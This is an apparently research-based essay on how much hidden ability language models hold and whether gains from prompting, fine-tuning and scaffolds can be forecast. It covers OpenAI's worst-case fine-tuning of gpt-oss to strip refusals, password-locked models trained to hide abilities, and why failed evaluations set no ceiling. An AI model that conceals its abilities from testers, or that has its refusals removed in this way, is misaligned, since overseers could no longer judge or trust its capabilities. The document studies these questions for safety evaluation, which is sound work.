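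Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on the AIME with the same output limit as the trained model, it brought no consistent gain over taking the most likely token at every step. The share of answers that ended without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that power sampling beats low temperature only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting results about reinforcement learning to the same factor, how well the base model already suits the task.

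### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in an answer the gain arises. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side. The base model generated the answer as usual, except that wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens.

| Setup on the 120 AIME problems | Solved in one attempt |
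|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model with its first word fixed as "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain (confidence interval 77% to 109%). The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but chose poorly at a small number of points. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes after it, which is why its answers became almost as long as the trained model's.

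The trained model nearly always begins its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered about a third of the gain from training, a small surprise about elicitation. Anyone with the base model could have done this without further training, but Zhang and colleagues had a reason to try that word because a trained model already opened its answers with it.

### Evidence that training adds ability

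Two replies to Yue and colleagues appeared in June 2026. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can gain ability even as its pass@256 score falls. If the model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise the pass@256 score, but it makes the model's answers more alike, and rare solutions to other problems may disappear.

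Their training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this account. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's level.

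The second result is better evidence than the count of newly solvable problems, because the base model may already have been able to solve some of those problems. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

Cai and colleagues avoided the dead zone by adding a little supervised fine-tuning. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's written solutions to 20 of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, counted across all five, the trained versions solved 226, but they failed 38 that the base models had solved.

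The low baseline scores make the size of this gain uncertain. Cai and colleagues report 20.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B in one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two groups may have used different versions and settings, but such a wide gap suggests that Cai and colleagues' test greatly understated the original model's ability. If so, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish and format its answers under their settings.

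Studies of models' internals disagree on whether further training builds new behaviour or strengthens what was already there. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal patterns linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. The paper takes them as evidence that training builds new behaviour, but the patterns may have been present earlier and too faint to detect. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the weights move in nearly a straight line during training, and interprets this as a sign that training strengthens solutions that dominated from the start.

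### What "already there" can mean

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the successes they found came within realistic limits, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts.

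*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the small steps of a solution until the model can complete long chains of steps that it previously couldn't. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts, so in 256 attempts it will probably succeed at least once. If the problem takes twenty steps, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If training then raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the ten-step problem 60% of the time and the twenty-step problem 36% of the time. Each step improved by the same amount in both problems, but a researcher using pass@256 would say that training brought out an existing ability on the ten-step problem and created a new one on the twenty-step problem.

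This illustration suggests that the two sides often describe the same process on problems of different lengths. It also fits the finding that results depend on how well the base model already suits the task.

A user who fine-tunes a released model gets the higher score whichever side is right. Both kinds of gain belong to the elicitation overhang B*(w) − B(w, t) if they come from techniques nobody yet knows. The dispute affects whether a tester could have foreseen the gain. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, a tester can sample 256 answers per problem from the base model and treat its pass@256 score as a rough upper limit on what such training would achieve in one attempt. That limit would have held in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where every algorithm they tried left the trained model's one-attempt score more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

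The limit doesn't hold for distillation. In Yue and colleagues' own results, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that learned from R1 clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. Someone with downloaded weights and access to a stronger model can therefore give the model abilities that repeated sampling of the original wouldn't reveal. Longer reinforcement learning may also do this on some tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a project, ProRL, that reported continued gains on some hard coding problems and plateaus on others.

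### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can estimate more directly what outsiders could add by doing the training itself before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, because anyone would be able to fine-tune them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

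Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model scored slightly above o3 on one and below o3 on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

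Training added little in cybersecurity. Scores on the hardest hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, every model scored zero on longer exercises that simulate an attack on a network. Several other methods, including choosing among proposed actions at each step, each added at most four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as giving up too early or misjudging time limits.

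OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI then released the weights. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the experiment is much more informative than testing only the released version, which refuses many of the relevant questions and so scores zero on one of the biology tests.

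Wallace and colleagues give reasons the true ceiling could be higher. Their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also expected modest gains because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. METR's 2024 results with GPT-4 are consistent with this. So the test gives a reasonable estimate of what a skilled team could have reached in mid-2025 with the methods tested. It can't cover methods developed later, when copies of the weights will still be available.

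### Abilities hidden behind a password

Testers want to know how often fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. This is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows in advance which hidden abilities they have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created hidden abilities on purpose. They trained a model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

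An ordinary prompt without the password gets only the weak answers, because the researchers trained the model to give them. The experiment therefore shows how much fine-tuning can recover when simple prompting fails, but not how well clever prompting works in general. The tests covered writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in programs, mostly with models of about 7 billion weights.

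On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, probably because one long answer contains a lot of information about how to respond. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Recovery was incomplete when the examples contained many errors. On explaining errors in programs, the model never scored as high as it did with the password, even after training on good examples.

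When Greenblatt and colleagues had only poor examples but could judge answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, as long as the examples were good enough to start from. They conclude that fine-tuning effectively brings out hidden abilities in current models but may be unreliable when a model is more capable than the people writing the examples. This exception matters because the most worrying abilities of future models may be ones no person has.

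### Why a failed search does not set a ceiling

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which ability they had hidden, had a test for it, and could tell when they had recovered it. A tester examining a new model has none of this for an ability nobody has thought of. If no one writes a test for a certain kind of attack, fine-tuning on other tasks will not produce a score for it. That fine-tuning might improve the ability by accident, as when training on one kind of problem unlocked performance on others, but the tester would still have to notice.

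The experiment also tests only fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal what a model could do with tools or scaffolds, or after a very large training run that teaches it new skills. Their models already had the ability before they were locked, and the locking changed the weights fairly lightly. Recovering that ability is therefore little evidence of whether later training could build an ability the model never had.

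Testing can still bound a model's success rate with current methods. If a model fails all of 256 independent attempts at a task, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. That bound is loose, since a model with a 1% chance would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, but more attempts will tighten it. The bound holds because every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution. Future methods are not a random sample of current ones, so no number of failed attempts with current methods gives a similar bound on what the model could do with future methods.

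A worst-case test is still useful evidence. If a strong team with a large budget adds four points, a small outside group is unlikely to add forty in the same month with the same methods. The faster methods improve, the less weight the result deserves a year later.

### Safety buffers and repeat tests

Developers can act early to allow for gains they can't foresee. Suppose a company decides that a model needs strict protections once it can solve 50% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, and expects later techniques to raise the score by as much as 15 points before the next test. It would then apply the protections at 35%, leaving a safety buffer of 15 points.

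It is hard to choose the size of the buffer because past gains differ so much. METR's scaffolds raised GPT-4's score by about 8 points, chain-of-thought examples raised the largest PaLM model's by 39, and Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's by 69 on one hacking test. An 8-point buffer would have been too small to cover the two larger gains, and a 69-point buffer would trigger protections for nearly every model. Buffers therefore work better against steady improvement than against a technique that suddenly makes a task possible.

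If a company repeats the tests at fixed intervals, the buffer only has to cover the gains between one test and the next. Each round can include the tools, scaffolds and training methods that have appeared since the last one. But new gains can go unmeasured until the next round. Kojima and colleagues published the prompt "Let's think step by step" in May 2022. A company that retested its models every six months might have measured the prompt's effect as late as November, while users could try it the day the paper appeared. Retesting also requires skilled staff to keep working on models that the company may be about to replace.

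Written commitments to do any of this are still weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They also note that better scaffolds can make new protections necessary even when the model hasn't changed.

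Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. The frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so an unexpected ability outside those categories might go untested. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether any margin is large enough.

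The scores cover only what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the audit's authors led the proposal on which the criteria rest. Anthropic rewrote its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026, so its 34% applies to an older version. Unrealistic criteria can't fully explain the low totals, though, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion from across the twelve would have scored 54%.

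### Correction after deployment

A company that hosts its own model can respond to a dangerous new technique by blocking certain requests, stopping customers from fine-tuning, retraining the model or withdrawing it. How well this works depends on how soon the company learns about the technique, which may be after someone has used it. Even then, the company can limit further harm, so a mistaken test result does less damage.

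None of these measures affects weights that people have already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to answer a question at release that a hosting company can revisit every few months.

Because OpenAI could not meaningfully intervene after releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much the model would add to what people could already do with other available models. On most of their biology tests, an existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so they judged the added risk to be small. They had not given the other models the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added.

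Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors may weaken their standards together over time. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a series of open-weight releases could bring the available models to High, or to the more severe level above it, even if each release added only a little to the one before. They expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. To prepare, they call for methods that would prevent users from fine-tuning a model toward certain tasks, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

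## Whether the gains can be forecast

A company that sets a safety buffer is forecasting how much better people will get at using its model before the next test. The claim that such gains are unforeseeable could mean that a forecaster can't predict which ability will appear, how large the gain will be, when it will come, or how much money and labour it will take.

A tester who doesn't know which ability will appear can't write a test for it. A company that misjudges the size of a gain will choose the wrong buffer, and one that misjudges its timing will retest too late. Cost determines who can use the gain, since far more people can add a sentence to a prompt than can spend a million dollars on computing.

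A forecast can be right about the kind of gain and badly wrong about its size. It was easy to predict that somebody would give tools to the models in Meta's hacking test, as Google did with its Naptime scaffold. But a forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gained only 0.03 on buffer overflows with one attempt, would have underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's gain by a factor of more than twenty.

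Predicting which ability will appear seems to be the hardest of the four. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the internal workings of models, lists this as unsolved, since nobody can yet say which abilities sufficiently advanced prompting or fine-tuning could bring out of a model, including abilities it may lack today. In the passage Willison quoted, Clark made the point about GPT-4 that if nobody knows the extent of what a model can do, nobody knows the full range of plausible misuses. Most forecasting methods therefore start from an ability someone has already named and try to predict the rest.

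### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Forecasting works well once models have begun to improve steadily at a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a common method in which researchers use small models to work out how loss falls as compute grows, then fit a second curve that links loss to the test score. If every existing model scores at chance, the second curve is flat and of little help.

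Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning can draw a signal from models that still score at chance. When they fine-tuned weak models on a task, scores began to rise at an earlier stage of scaling than with prompting alone, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues used this pattern to make forecasts in four steps.

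1. They took copies of OpenLLaMA models, saved at intervals during pretraining, and measured the pretraining loss of each. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on the tests, so a half-trained copy could stand in for a smaller model.
2. They fine-tuned the copies of the smallest model, which has 3 billion weights, on random subsets of the training data for a task. The useful subsets were often only a few hundred examples.
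3. For each amount of data D, they located the point of emergence E, the loss below which the score starts to rise. They modelled the score as A · max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's loss, B is the score at chance and A is the slope after the rise begins.
4. They fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to show how E moves with D, and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

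The emergence law is

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

where k, α and C are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses. Take invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70, with natural logarithms. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, models start to succeed once their loss is below 2.13. With 500 examples the loss has to be below 2.01, and with five examples, the number in a typical prompt, below 1.78. If the best model today has a loss of 1.90, it can learn the task from 500 examples but will fail with a prompt. The law predicts that a larger model will need only the prompt once its loss drops below 1.78, and the known relation between compute and loss shows roughly how much larger it must be.

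Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where larger OpenLLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, had shown the ability but none of the 3-billion-weight copies had. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point. In the table below, the error column uses all the copies of the small model, and the last column compares the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with the compute of the first model that had the ability.

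| Benchmark | What it tests | Error in nats | Compute ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school-level maths problems | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

A fourfold increase in compute is small in this field. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a forecaster would have needed three fourfold forecasts in a row to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For abilities that already improve smoothly, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has made predictions across a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

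The forecasts can also fail without warning. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the most capable copy raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, about ten times the permitted margin, and the method's uncertainty estimate assigned almost no probability to the true value. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although forecasts from both earlier and later copies succeeded. Snell and colleagues could recognise these failures because the larger models already existed, but nobody can check a forecast this way before the model is trained.

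They made one forecast of that kind. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% in one attempt. Fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence here too. The law predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No public LLaMA 2 model is that large, so the forecast remains untested.

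The result means that a dangerous ability which appears today only after fine-tuning may appear in the next model with just a prompt. If a developer fine-tunes its model on a dangerous task and the score rises, the developer learns what people who can fine-tune this model could already do, and what ordinary users of its successor may be able to do. Testing with prompts alone would probably miss this warning. On MMLU, neither adding examples to the prompt nor automatically optimising the model's input moved the point of emergence much. Fine-tuning that allowed only a very restricted change to the weights moved it about as far as full fine-tuning.

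The method can't predict which ability will appear, because somebody must first think of the task and collect examples of it. It measures time in training compute, so predicting a calendar date would also require a forecast of how fast companies scale up. The models differed only in size and amount of pretraining data, except for two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. The second version acquired the MMLU ability earlier, and the method predicted that order, but only after Snell and colleagues had fitted a separate law for each version. They don't know whether their laws carry over to models with a different design or kind of training, or to agents, which have to combine many skills at once. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence, and leave open whether it speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there.

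### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training models altogether. They collected scores for 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and found that the scores rose and fell together. Three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first of them, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then predicted a model's accuracy p on some other task from these three numbers:

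log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's combined scores, and a regression estimates the β values and α. The left-hand side makes accuracy follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, so it stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply, then levels off.

Ruan and colleagues tested the predictions by fitting the curves on 47 weaker models, those trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, and checking them on 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted the stronger models' higher scores on four tasks from Wei, Tay and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, two of them arithmetic, and were much more accurate than curves based on training compute. In a separate test with models trained to follow instructions, scores on simple benchmarks predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, even though every model used for fitting was much weaker.

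They treated chain-of-thought prompting the same way. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary examples and another to scores with worked examples, and took the distance between the curves as the predicted gain from the technique. The curves matched the stronger models' scores, and the gain from chain of thought grew quickly as models improved. The gain from taking a majority vote over five answers grew much more slowly.

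This interaction misled anyone who tried chain of thought only on the smallest PaLM, where it did slight harm. Ruan and colleagues had dozens of models, including small ones such as Microsoft's Phi that begin to benefit unusually early, so the trend was visible before the largest models confirmed it. A forecaster doesn't need them all, since 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as 47.

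Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had results for 20 new models, including the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and they report that the predictions held up. This test is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because nobody could have tuned the curves to models that didn't exist yet.

The curves can forecast how a known technique will perform on a new model. For chain of thought, for example, someone had to invent the technique and test it on a few dozen models before there was a curve to extend. For a released model, the technique itself is the unknown, and the curves give no information about a method that has no scores. Ruan and colleagues also leave out fine-tuning and heavy computation at answer time, which have since become two of the main sources of improvement.

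### Forecasting when an ability will arrive

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines when abilities appear during a training run. It compares ten versions of each size of Pythia, a family of small public models. The versions differ only in their random starting weights. In one test, the model is given the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and has to continue with 9. At the smallest sizes, some versions never learned this. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, so size helps predict when a typical run will learn the task, but the timing in a particular run depends partly on chance.

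*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that a forecaster can still give advance notice of a new ability by monitoring the training run. Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. A simpler internal part, which looks at the immediately preceding token, forms first. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points, and induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The simpler part crossed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier, roughly 15% of the run. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

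Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The predicted interval contained the true arrival in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms on control runs, where Howe had made induction impossible to learn. But in a language designed to make the rule fail, where looking at the preceding token was useful for reasons other than induction, it raised a false alarm in all 10 control runs until Howe also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour.

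The 975-step gap wasn't stable either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, more than doubled it. The internal sign appeared after about 84% of the time the ability took to emerge, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with that proportion. The new rule passed a further blind test on five runs.

All of this comes from tiny networks and an ability whose precursor other researchers had already identified, and Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities of that kind. Watching for a precursor might help a company fine-tuning its own model, but it can't help with a prompt or scaffold that somebody invents later, because the weights don't change and there is no training run to watch.

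### Forecasting techniques that don't exist yet

In 2024, two researchers working on risk assessment tried to forecast post-training enhancements, with a focus on models whose weights a developer publishes or a thief steals, since such models keep improving as people find things to add. They extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to estimate how compute-equivalent gains had grown over time. The estimates were very rough, and the researchers mainly concluded that existing data were insufficient and someone needed to run experiments. They prioritized learning how well different enhancements combine, and measuring gains on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities instead of on an average of tasks.

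Uncertainty about how enhancements combine can be enough to make a forecast useless. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a typical enhancement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. If three enhancements multiply, their joint gain is between 125 and 27,000 times. If they all fix the same weakness, the joint gain may be no more than the largest of the three, which could be as low as 5 times. Davidson and colleagues expect less than the full product, but that still leaves a range far too wide for setting a buffer.

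Companies have not filled the gap. METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for enhancements that could come from the developer's later work or from outsiders, especially if someone steals the weights. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework a score of 25% for how it takes enhancements into account. According to the framework, the company incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but the framework doesn't give the size of that uncertainty or of any buffer. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the company run forecasting exercises to justify its assumptions, which they say matters more for reasoning models because users can often improve the results by paying for more computation.

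Public forecasts of when general AI will arrive are weak evidence that people foresaw reasoning models. *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post, observes that these forecasts barely moved after OpenAI's o1 and o3. The date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, but it had been drifting between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. The post suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for the gain, since training models to reason step by step was not a new idea. That is possible, but the date could also have stayed steady because forecasters expected some other advance that turned out to be slower.

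### How much is still untapped

Without a working forecast, people use indirect evidence to argue about the size of the overhang. Gabriel Alfour's LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* and its replies contain the main arguments on both sides. Alfour had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture. The participants discuss GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a current model, so the exchange probably took place later that year.

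Alfour bases his case on the race to the next model, on history and on his own experience. Most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown when OpenAI released it, and he says he saw the same pattern in his work on open-source models. He says an hour spent learning prompting techniques still brings "massive returns". A safety test would therefore give a reliable upper limit on a model's abilities only if today's testers were better at drawing them out than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

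The history is the strongest part of Alfour's argument, but it concerns models that had little or no post-training, and a model from 2025 has had a great deal. When a commenter asked for an example, Alfour listed techniques such as fine-tuning and scaffolding but named no task, so his claim about current models has no direct evidence.

His claim about prompting is easier to check. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether 38 prompts improved predictions of future events by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most made a negligible difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events happen) helped slightly, and encouraging Bayesian reasoning, a standard way to update beliefs on evidence, made accuracy markedly worse. A second study, which used longer combined prompts and included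 OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, also found little benefit. Forecasting is only one kind of task, and an hour of skilled trial and error may find better prompts than a fixed list contains. Still, the results suggest that large gains from prompting were the exception for models of that generation.

The commenter who thought reinforcement learning had used up the easy gains, however, limited that claim to the kinds of task that companies train on. Messier work, where success is hard to check, may have benefited less. As a rough bound, the commenter proposed assuming that better elicitation could raise a model's performance on messy tasks to its level on the tasks it was trained on. Using vastly more computing per task, perhaps as much as a human worker's wages would buy, might bring a model's performance forward by 6 to 12 months, but would be too expensive for most purposes.

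Another participant supported this position with METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which OpenAI's post-training added far more than METR's own scaffolding. The participant also cited SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, where Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold. METR's 2026 comparison of commercial and simpler scaffolds fits this position. Land's expensive lead on ARC-AGI-2 fits it too, because newer models soon narrowed that lead, as one would expect if heavy computing brings progress forward by a few months. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence for Alfour than it appears, because OpenAI's products already used the memory settings that the official test lacked.

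All this evidence comes from coding, maths and puzzles, the areas companies train on most heavily. A third participant pointed to tests where agents run a small business or work together through a web browser. The agents made basic mistakes that the participant saw much less often in Claude Code, which has a better scaffold and more training behind it. Anthropic had similarly attributed many of Claude's errors in an experiment running a shop to missing tools and instructions. Someone else replied that models are simply worse at operating a browser than at writing code, so more errors there needn't mean more untapped ability. Both explanations are probably partly true, and only further work on the scaffolds would show how much each one explains.

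The proposed bound is based on what current training has drawn out, so it covers only behaviour already within the model's reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for training that makes a model more reliable at things it can already reach, and "creation" for training that puts new behaviour within reach. Reinforcement learning can do either, so knowing that a company used it isn't enough to tell which kind of gain the company got. Distillation from a stronger model could exceed the bound, as it can with the pass@256 limit.

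The first commenter had reasoned that little room for gains remains, because GPT-5's highest reasoning setting is already expensive and probably a reasonable use of computing power. Another participant replied that a method can be reasonable without being anywhere near the best.

The two sides are closest on dangerous abilities, which matter most for safety. The commenter who thought the overhang had held steady or shrunk also found it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem. Companies train models hard on coding because it earns money, but they have no commercial reason to bring out a model's skill at making pathogens, and they train it to refuse such requests. The argument that reinforcement learning has used up the easy gains is therefore weakest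 for the abilities that safety tests are meant to find.

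## The two arguments for unforeseeable danger, premise by premise

Writers on AI policy often treat the two kinds of surprise as one. They cite sudden jumps in larger models alongside discoveries about existing models, then conclude that nobody can foresee the dangers of models already in use.

### How policy texts join the two surprises

Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, which they call the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem." They give three reasons. Some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, improve suddenly as models grow. A model could be good at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible. People who modify a model after its release can also cause unexpected jumps in its capabilities.

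These observations concern a larger model, an incomplete test and a new technique, and they call for different remedies. In their proposed safety standards, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers deal with jumps from scale by avoiding large leaps in capability from one generation of models to the next. They suggest repeating the risk assessment and updating the safeguards to deal with discoveries after release.

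They suggest starting by regulating models trained with a very large amount of compute, perhaps 10²⁶ operations, which fits only the first remedy. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government tracking large numbers of AI chips could spot a big training run but would miss the later enhancements, which take little compute. Bengio and colleagues add that compute thresholds may work less well now that developers can improve a model by giving it more compute when it runs.

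In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) gives the same problem as one reason AI companies need a team that checks their risk management and reports directly to the board. He explains in the introduction that as developers train bigger models, new abilities can emerge unpredictably, and some might be dangerous, such as deceiving people, exploiting software flaws or giving instructions for acquiring biological weapons. In a footnote, he mentions critics who doubt that emergence is a basic property of scaling, and others who find the concept poorly defined.

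The *International AI Safety Report 2026* carries more official weight, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably", without saying whether they mean during training or afterwards. In the chapter on the years to 2030, they give the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once prompted to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. They call such jumps "emergent capabilities" and warn that these make it hard to anticipate when AI systems will gain strategically important abilities.

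The example describes an elicitation surprise, because the prompt made the difference. Mixing elicitation with scale probably goes back to Wei, Tay and colleagues, who counted chain-of-thought prompting as emergent because it helps only large models. But a government that wanted to guard against the surprise in the example would have to watch for new prompts, and would miss it if it watched only for larger training runs.

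Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues say separately that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do when they train it, and that nobody can give firm, quantified assurance that an existing system will not behave harmfully. They note that a model's effective abilities can improve after its initial development as people give it more computing time. They also say that results depend heavily on the prompt and the test examples, so it is difficult to prove that a system cannot do a dangerous task. None of these points about existing systems depends on a sudden jump in ability with scale.

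### The argument from scale

Written out in steps, the argument that relies on emergence runs like this:

1. Some abilities appear abruptly as developers train larger models.
2. Results from smaller models do not predict these abilities.
3. Dangerous abilities may be among them.
4. Therefore, nobody can foresee the dangers of deployed models.

Critics of the claim that capabilities jump abruptly say that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of the jumps. This objection matters less for dangerous abilities than for exam scores, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing too. An attack on a computer network can fail if one step fails, so smooth improvement in each step can still abruptly change what an attacker achieves.

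The premise about prediction is weaker than it was when Wei, Tay and colleagues published their list. Snell and colleagues forecast when abilities would appear using models with 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the first model that had them. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so at that rate these forecasts would give five to eleven months' warning. That is enough time to prepare a test, but the forecasts only cover tasks that somebody has already chosen. The premise still holds for abilities nobody has thought of, and for most abilities several years ahead.

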